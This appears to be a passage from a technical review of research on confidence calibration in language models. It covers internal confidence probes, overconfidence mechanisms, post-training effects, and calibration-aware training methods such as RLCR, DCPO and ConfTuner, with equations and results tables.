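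The main results also held for mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions, a scale from 0 to 100 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They partly held for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Overwriting the line break had no effect in Magistral, apparently because the model also carried confidence information in its chain of reasoning, especially in the last token. Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so a model can evidently store a confidence after the answer and still give nearly every answer the same rating.

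### More than token probability, but not more accurate

The stored confidence seems to be more than a copy of the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the logarithms of the answer's token probabilities in six ways, including their average and minimum. Together, these summaries explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%. Steering and patching the activations at the token just before the answer did not affect the rating, even though those activations determine the probabilities of the answer's first token.

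Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the extra 38% helps predict the number the model will write, not whether the answer is right. The average token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the rating did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. So either some of the additional information is irrelevant to correctness, or the model uses it badly.

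### Internal signals of accuracy

Other researchers have used probes to look for a better estimate elsewhere in the network. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models attempt each question 50 times. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict the share of correct attempts. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at $r = 0.80$. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

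Miao and Ungar then compared the weights of the two probes, $w_1$ and $w_2$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of the two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, and that the better estimate does not appear in the text it writes.

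A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. Orthogonal probes can also give correlated predictions, since the correlation depends on $w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together. Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stronger test with ten directions each for accuracy and confidence. Removing the ten that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. But the best-matched combinations of the two sets had correlations of up to 0.40, so the two signals are largely but not entirely separate.

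Miao and Ungar got their most surprising result from prompts that ask for a rating and a solution together. Here they compared different directions, computed by subtracting the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and likewise for accuracy. With a prompt that asked only for confidence, the cosine between these directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt it was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15, which they call "reasoning contamination". However, the joint prompt told the model to give its rating before solving the problem, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal may be an effect of announcing a task, and it is little evidence of how confidence changes while a model works.

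Steering confirmed that the direction for stated confidence affects the output. A vector from the base model moved the average confidence of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 88.4% down to 38.6% or up to 98.6%, depending on the vector's sign. The vector may partly represent compliance with instructions, because Miao and Ungar built it by comparing the same question under eleven prompts, most of which told the model how cautious or confident to be. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also applied steering to abstention.

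Miao and Ungar also used the probe to correct the stated number. The probe estimates the model's accuracy on each question, and software picks the steering strength that should make the model state that estimate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this cut ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. All the new information comes from the probe, so an engineer could use its estimate directly and skip the steering. The evaluation averages confidence and accuracy over 50 attempts per question and includes no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the method can identify individual wrong answers.

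Probes have outperformed stated confidence in other studies. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared the two in reasoning models from the Qwen and Ministral families. A probe trained only on trivia had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC, including on other sets of factual questions. On mathematics it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes outperformed stated confidence in three domains and had lower calibration error when they read the activations after the solution. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected that an intermediate step of a computation was corrupt, while the stated confidence mostly depended on whether the final output looked plausible.

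### What the probes may be measuring

A probe that predicts correctness may instead be detecting something correlated with it, such as the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in the reasoning, activations added little to comparisons across questions once difficulty was taken into account, but still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

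The stated number may also reflect the model's judgement of whether its answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected wrong answers that the model judged correct and right answers that it judged incorrect. Probes trained to detect correctness often scored these wrong answers higher than the right ones. In all four instruction-tuned models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, the direction for the model's judgement carried over to other domains, but the direction for actual correctness did not.

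This weakens the claim that the model has an accurate internal estimate but doesn't state it. A probe can measure the model's confidence more finely than a stated number that is nearly always 95, and so rank answers better, but still miss the errors the model is most confident about. Other results are consistent with this. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe passed a larger share of wrong solutions when the model lacked a necessary ability than when the solution was a near miss. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a probe's output in Qwen2.5-7B changed with whichever answer the model kept in a conversation. A stopping rule based on such a probe could end the reasoning when the model has settled on a wrong answer.

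### Components that push the number up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise its stated confidence. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's activations separately. The researchers had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer questions and then rate each answer from 0 to 99. To measure the pull towards high ratings before the model wrote one, they used

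$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z_c,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ holds six numbers from 70 to 99, $\mathcal{L}$ holds six from 0 to 30, and $z_c$ is the score the network gives to the first token of the number $c$ before it converts scores to probabilities.

They replaced each of the models' wrong answers with the right one and kept the cases in which this sharply lowered $L$. Then they estimated how much each component contributed to the difference. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across datasets. The 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, alone reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the tendency towards high ratings.

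Substituting the right answer made a model less confident, but in a control experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, wrong answers had a similar effect. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the right answer, "politician", and also with "priest" and "board game". Across the selected questions, $L$ fell by 8.50 with the right answer, 7.71 with a plausible wrong one and 8.68 with an unrelated phrase. The components therefore raise confidence in the model's own answer, whether or not it is true.

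Zhao and colleagues then subtracted the direction of inflated confidence from the ten most important components while the model wrote its rating. As an alternative, they replaced the output of these components with an average. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, both changes greatly reduced the ECE:

| Intervention | Llama-3.2-3B: ECE | Llama-3.2-3B: Brier | Qwen2.5-3B: ECE | Qwen2.5-3B: Brier |
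|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Replacement with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.295 | 0.244 |

Llama's low ECE of 0.018 doesn't show that its ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, because the model that always writes "80%" also has a low ECE. If a share $p$ of a model's answers are right and it states $p$ every time, its Brier score is $p(1-p)$. For $p = 0.20$ that is 0.16, almost exactly Llama's score, so Llama may be giving nearly every answer the same rating. The results for steering at 0.6 and 0.8 fit the same explanation. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the ECE by two thirds but made the Brier score worse, which almost certainly means that the ratings became worse at separating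 right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC would settle whether they did, but Zhao and colleagues don't report it.

Qwen's results at strength 0.8 suggest that it always writes 0. Its ECE and Brier score are both 0.170, and for a model that always writes 0, both equal its accuracy, because the error is 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one. If Qwen does get about 17% of answers right, stating 17% every time would give a Brier score of 0.141. The best steered result, 0.130, is only slightly better, so at moderate strength the ratings probably keep a little information about which answers are right.

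Always reporting 50% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the model's accuracy. On MMLU, the best steered scores were 0.242 for Llama, slightly better than this baseline, and 0.263 for Qwen, slightly worse.

Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method, also achieved lower ECE than the best steering in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues made. It uses labelled answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated numbers into probabilities. It reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008, and it normally leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The study is more useful as evidence about where high stated numbers come from than as a method for improving stated numbers.

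### Confidence that depends too little on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, blame overconfidence on what they call answer-independence: the model states much the same confidence whatever its answer. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities of each possible rating. For two such distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

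$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r P(r)\ln\frac{P(r)}{M(r)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r Q(r)\ln\frac{Q(r)}{M(r)},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for ones that don't overlap. The values clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger ones.

The small divergence alone doesn't identify a cause. If a model rates nearly everything 9 out of 9, the divergence will be small whatever makes the ratings high. The comparison also included pairs of wrong answers, which may deserve the same low confidence. Seo and colleagues got stronger evidence from a masking test. When they replaced the answer with padding tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still stated high confidence.

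Their remedy is fine-tuning, a short round of further training. From trivia questions that a model could answer, they built one to two thousand training examples, each with a right answer and a wrong one that the model had also produced. Training pushed the two confidence distributions apart, with the higher confidence on the right answer, and encouraged the two average confidences to add up to 1. It also kept the right answer probable, to protect the model's ability to answer. AUROC rose on trivia, on MMLU and on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning:

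| Model | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.562 → 0.770 | 0.508 → 0.692 | 0.505 → 0.579 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.516 → 0.747 | 0.515 → 0.627 | 0.521 → 0.593 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.527 → 0.774 | 0.501 → 0.659 | 0.509 → 0.578 |

Here the ranking did improve, though the gain shrank on unfamiliar tasks and was small on logical reasoning. Seo and colleagues checked answer accuracy for Llama and Gemma and found that it changed by at most about three percentage points. After training, the models also stated much lower confidence when the answer was masked.

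These results don't necessarily mean that ignoring the answer was the main cause of the overconfidence. The training examples also show the model which answers are right, which alone could improve the ranking. ConfTuner, a rival method that trains the stated number with a version of the Brier score, had higher AUROCs than ADVICE for Gemma and Mistral on all three datasets, but lower ones for Llama.

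### How far the accounts conflict

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's rating collapses when the model can't read the answer, while Seo and colleagues found that the ratings of two smaller models stay high. The likeliest explanation for this conflict is that the models differ. Gemma 3 27B used both ends of the scale, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so there was plenty of variation in its ratings to trace. The smaller models had AUROCs barely above 0.5 and mostly gave high ratings. Size may not explain the difference, since Gemma 3 is also a newer generation and the two teams hid the answer in different ways.

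Zhao and colleagues also seem to contradict Seo and colleagues, since replacing the answer in a 3B model strongly reduced the pull towards high ratings. But they had selected cases in which this happened. Also, on trivia, Seo and colleagues compared answers that the model had generated, whereas Zhao and colleagues used answers from outside. A model that gives high confidence to any answer it might have generated would produce both results.

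Miao and Ungar's findings are compatible with a confidence stored after the answer, because their models predicted whether they would solve a problem, while Gemma judged an answer that was already written. A model could have separate signals for these two judgments, but neither study tests whether it does.

How overconfident a model is also depends heavily on the set-up. Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using trivia questions and verbal ratings. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.647 for the same model, using PopQA and numbers from 0 to 99. A mechanism found under one prompt may therefore matter less under another. When Zhao and colleagues reworded their confidence question in three ways, they again found six to eight of the ten most important components in Qwen2.5-3B. Kumaran and colleagues tried several rating formats but did not vary the wording within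 a format.

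## How post-training inflates confidence, and training that counters it

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU to see how post-training affects confidence, which they measured as the probability of the answer letter. They ran each tuned model twice, first with the plain prompt the base model got and then with the chat template.

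| Model | Accuracy: base → tuned with template | ECE: base | ECE: tuned | ECE: tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
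| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning added 13 percentage points to the ECE and the chat template added almost 3 more. Tuning alone added 32 points for Gemma 3 4B but only 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The template raised the ECE of all six models by at most 5 points, an increase small enough that it could be chance in any single model. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the paper are exact multiples of 1/285, so the test probably had only 285 questions, five for each MMLU subject.

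The paper describes an ECE calculated over all four options, but its figures only fit a calculation on the chosen option. Gemma 3 4B with the template has a Brier score of 0.416 at 58% accuracy. If that score were averaged over four options whose probabilities add up to 1, it could not exceed about 0.32 at that accuracy. The reported ECEs are therefore more comparable to those in other papers than the description suggests.

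Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in each of the four options in turn. When the models answered in percentages, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 for the tuned ones and 0.61 with the template. These values are high partly because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that answers "95%" for every option has an ECE of 0.70.

Post-training can raise a model's stated confidence and still improve its calibration. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, had three pairs of base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters choose an answer and then state the probability that it was right. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence rose from 49.2% before tuning to 90.4% after, while accuracy stayed at 82.2%. The base model's confidence was much too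 low and the tuned model's somewhat too high, so the ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. Across three models and three datasets, the ECE of stated confidence fell in six of nine cases, while the ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine.

The two studies seem to disagree about stated confidence in base models because they measured confidence in different things. A base model that writes about 50% for everything does fairly well when most of the options are wrong and badly when most of the answers are right. Neither study reports AUROCs, so it is unclear whether tuning makes the stated numbers less informative.

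### Confidence in a model's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer depends partly on whether the chat template labels the answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. On MMLU, the six models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. The researchers call this ownership bias, and it is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They also found it on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options.

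Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy remedy. It lowered the average ECE on MMLU by 9.8 points with P(True), 17.9 with percentages and 26.1 with phrases. GPT-5.2 also improved, by 7.7 to 11.3 points. But for percentages, ECE fell by almost as much as average confidence, and subtracting the same amount from every report would do the same. Without AUROCs, there is no evidence that the new framing makes confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

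Some of the difference may also come from the wording, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Most of the "own" answers were options that the researchers had put in the model's turn.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

To train a language model on human preferences, developers have people compare pairs of replies, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher on the reward model.

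In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence. They took replies from a standard test set and added a random confidence score out of 10, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy of a reply above an otherwise identical low-confidence copy, even when people had rejected the reply.

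A biased reward model does not necessarily make the language model overconfident, especially if the training prompts never ask it to state its confidence. In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after ordinary reinforcement learning in nine of twelve comparisons, although they write that this training worsened calibration. Much of the drop in ECE came from better answers. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose by 19 points and ECE fell by 18.

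Leng and colleagues got better evidence from a variant of the training. They added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so that the biased reward model scored the stated numbers themselves. When Llama 3 8B answered without reasoning, its stated confidence was then almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.607 before reinforcement learning to 0.505 after it on science questions, and from 0.589 to 0.511 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

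Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trains the reward model further, so that it scores good replies higher when they state high confidence and bad replies higher when they state low confidence. The second removes the stated confidence before scoring the reply, then rewards high confidence only if the score is above a running average. On CommonsenseQA without reasoning, the ECE of Llama 3 8B was 0.173 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 0.121 with the first remedy and 0.046 with the second. AUROC was 0.582, 0.557 and 0.584 respectively, so stated confidence did not become better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Both remedies also depend on the reward model's judgement of a reply, which is not the same as correctness.

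### Collapse onto the preferred answer

Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B. A model that matched their preferences would give A 70% of the probability it assigns to the two replies. Xiao, Hou and colleagues observe in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) that preference training usually pushes this share well above the share of people who prefer A, an effect known as preference collapse. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

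This explanation concerns token probabilities and fits the rise in ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. Xiao and colleagues then trained the tuned models further on labelled questions from the relevant field, which reduced ECE from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. This doesn't confirm the explanation, because training on labelled answers would reduce overconfidence whatever its cause. When they continued this training to gain more accuracy, calibration and accuracy began to conflict, and they had to add a penalty for miscalibration.

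### Rewards and tests that only count right answers

For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can skip the reward model and give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the AUROC was 0.50, and the ECE and Brier score both equalled the error rate of 0.37, exactly as they would for a model that always states 100% confidence. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

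Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found much the same in Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several replies to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Across five mathematics tests, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532. The ECE still improved, from 0.435 to 0.372, because accuracy rose by 11 points.

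Under a right-or-wrong reward, a model can earn the full reward by putting all its probability on a single right reply or by spreading it over several right replies. Ma and colleagues' proof that the best possible model must put it all on one reply therefore claims too much.

Benchmarks may also push models towards overconfidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A developer who selects models by these scores will favour the ones that guess. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

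*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the same incentive in specific tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA have no "I don't know" option. WildBench gives partial credit, but its rubric appears to score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with small errors.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty. For example, if a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and an abstention scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score only when $p - 3(1-p) > 0$, where $p$ is the probability of being right. That means guessing only when $p$ is above 75%. They argue from incentives and don't report an experiment that trains models under different grading. Their argument explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence, since a model could guess on every question and still write "20%" after the answer.

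### Why a Brier penalty favours the true probability

Let $\eta$ be the probability that an answer is right, $c$ the outcome (1 or 0) and $q$ the stated confidence. With a right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \eta,$$

which doesn't contain $q$. The model earns the same whether it states 5% or 100%, so the reward gives it no reason to state an accurate number and nothing to correct one that is too high.

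A Brier penalty changes this. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-c)^2\bigr] = \eta(1-q)^2 + (1-\eta)q^2 = (q-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only at $q = \eta$, so the average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and $0.35^2 + 0.24 \approx 0.36$ for stating 95%.

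The penalty can't be the whole reward, because a model could avoid it by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0%. Damani and colleagues therefore add it to the reward for correctness, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

A model that states the true probability $\eta$ that its answer is right earns an expected reward of $\eta - \eta(1-\eta) = \eta^2$. This grows with $\eta$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The expected logarithmic penalty is also smallest when the model states the true probability, but combining it with the reward for correctness can favor a wrong answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn an average of $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence,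 would earn 0.

### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model could not always know the answer. They ran a separate experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. The table gives results for the type of question used in training and, under "elsewhere", the average over five or six datasets from other sources.

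| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
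| Mathematics, RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

In both fields, RLCR reduced accuracy by less than one point and made the stated confidence informative as well as better calibrated. The gains partly carried over to other datasets, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still too high to treat the stated confidence as a reliable probability. On those datasets, the model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so its confidences in different answers to one question often added up to more than 100%.

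The warm-up was a short round of training on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. It improved the ranking considerably but lowered accuracy elsewhere by about seven points, perhaps because the model lost some of what it had learnt.

A separate network trained to predict the ordinary model's errors did about as well as RLCR on familiar questions. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.78 and its ECE was 0.10. On unfamiliar questions, its AUROC fell to 0.55, so RLCR's advantage was clearest there. Using the separate network also requires running a second large model.

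The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

Smaller models respond similarly to the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. Rewards closer to scoring only correctness generally left the models more overconfident. With a Brier reward, Qwen2.5-3B was well calibrated on mathematics. Qwen3-4B was an exception to the pattern on one dataset, where it often failed to follow the required format.

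### The cost on hard problems

RLCR seemed to reduce accuracy more when Ma and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, though not on 500 problems from MATH. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for the ordinary GRPO model that also had to state its confidence. On the programming test LiveCodeBench v5, it was 26.7% compared with 32.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the seven-point gap is weak evidence by itself, but the lower score on LiveCodeBench supports it.

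The reward formula suggests one reason. At a stated confidence $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. If the model states 10% on a hard problem, a right answer therefore adds only 0.2 to the reward, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of replies, which partly offsets this, but differences in stated confidence can still outweigh differences in correctness.

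Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between the two aims. If an overconfident model is more confident in its right replies than in its wrong ones, an update that favours right replies also raises its average confidence. But they leave out of their proof that the same update raises accuracy. In their set-up, accuracy rises at least as fast as confidence, so the gap between the two does not widen.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

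Their remedy may work even if this explanation is wrong. In DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), the reward for correctness affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a second reward affects only the tokens of the stated confidence. The second reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target, which combines whether that reply was right with the share of right answers among all the sampled replies to the question.

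Mixing the outcome with the share of right answers matters because stating the true probability does not minimise the average distance from the outcome. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average distance of 0.48, while stating 100% gives 0.40. Using only the outcome would therefore push a model towards 0% or 100%. The share of right answers gives a target in between, but it is the same for every reply to a question, so it doesn't distinguish right replies from wrong ones.

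| Qwen3-8B (2026) | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: ECE | AIME 2024: AUROC | LiveCodeBench v5: accuracy | LiveCodeBench v5: ECE | LiveCodeBench v5: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.556 | 32.0% | 0.393 | 0.693 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.823 | 26.7% | 0.231 | 0.785 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.914 | 31.4% | 0.223 | 0.796 |

DCPO kept almost all the accuracy of GRPO and ranked answers slightly better than RLCR. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, average accuracy over five mathematics tests fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. This result is better evidence for the method than the proof is. They trained and tested each model within one field, so these results don't show whether its confidence is reliable in other fields.

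Fine-tuning can also train the confidence without reinforcement learning. ConfTuner, the method that the comparison with ADVICE included, comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*. The model answers a question, and the software reads the probability $\pi_i$ that it would next write each number $i$ from 0 to $N$, where $N$ is 9 or 100. The training loss is the Brier penalty averaged over these numbers:

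$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \pi_i\left(c-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

By the same derivation as before, the loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $\eta$. The method only needs a label for whether each answer was right, and it doesn't need repeated samples to estimate the model's accuracy on a question.

Li and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on HotpotQA. The ECE on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over four other datasets, it fell from 0.226 to 0.125 for Llama, from 0.380 to 0.210 for Ministral and from 0.315 to 0.254 for Qwen. AUROC also improved overall, and this improvement carried over when the models stated their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low" instead of as a number.

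### Losses on the decision token

Some systems need only a one-token decision, such as "safe" or "unsafe" for a message that a moderator might remove. Their designers can use that token's probability as the confidence, so they don't have to ask the model for a number. After a chain of reasoning, though, this probability is nearly always close to 1. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning can't correct this, because it only reinforces replies that the model already produces, and the decision token has a moderate probability in almost none of them.

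They therefore exclude the decision token from the GRPO reward and give it a separate loss. This loss pulls the token's probability towards 1 when the decision is right, and pulls the probabilities of all the options towards equality when it is wrong. They trained on 500 examples for each task, none of them from the second dataset of each pair below.

| Qwen3-8B (2026) | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: ECE | With the new loss: accuracy | With the new loss: ECE |
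|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83.8% | 0.148 | 82.4% | 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 94.4% | 0.049 | 95.6% | 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.8% | 0.107 | 88.5% | 0.071 |
| XSTest (not in training) | 86.2% | 0.135 | 88.7% | 0.064 |

ECE fell on all four datasets, and also for the versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points, for Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA. Yaldiz and colleagues report no AUROCs, so the new probabilities may still be a poor guide to which individual answers are wrong.

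Plain fine-tuning on the correct decision, without reasoning, gave a lower ECE than the new loss in nine of the twelve comparisons, though GRPO was on average about three points more accurate than plain fine-tuning. Post-training therefore doesn't have to damage calibration, and its effect depends on what it rewards.

The new loss also has a built-in bias towards overconfidence. With $K$ options and a probability $\eta$ that the decision is right, the loss is smallest when the decision token has the probability

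$$\eta + \frac{1-\eta}{K},$$

because even a wrong decision has a target of $1/K$. For a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" that is right 60% of the time, the best probability under this loss is 80%.

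## Token probabilities as a measure of confidence

Software that can read a model's token probabilities doesn't have to ask the model how confident it is. The probabilities vary continuously, so they allow finer thresholds than stated confidence, which clusters on a few repeated values. But they measure how predictable the text is, and a false answer can be very predictable. Token probabilities can be turned into a confidence score in several ways.

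### Scores for a single token

On a multiple-choice question, the usual score is the probability of the letter the model chooses. It has a raw and a normalised version,

$$\hat p_{\text{raw}} = P(\ell^*), \qquad \hat p_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} P(\ell)},$$

where $\ell^*$ is the chosen letter and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of valid letters. Suppose a model gives 0.36 to "B", 0.04 to the other three letters together, and 0.60 to words such as "The" that would begin a sentence. The raw score is 0.36 and the normalised score is 0.90. The raw score is low mainly because the model was about to answer in a different format.

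Papers often report both versions under the same name. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared them in five small instruction-tuned models, on five datasets with five prompts each. Switching from one version to the other changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral 7B on film reviews, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. Their software used one rule to identify the model's answer and another to decide whether the answer was right, which inflated the average change. With a single rule, the average change was 0.114, still as large as many of the effects reported in papers on calibration.

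Entropy and margin use more of the distribution. Entropy, applied earlier to stated numbers, here measures the spread of probability over all possible next tokens. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, $m = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$.

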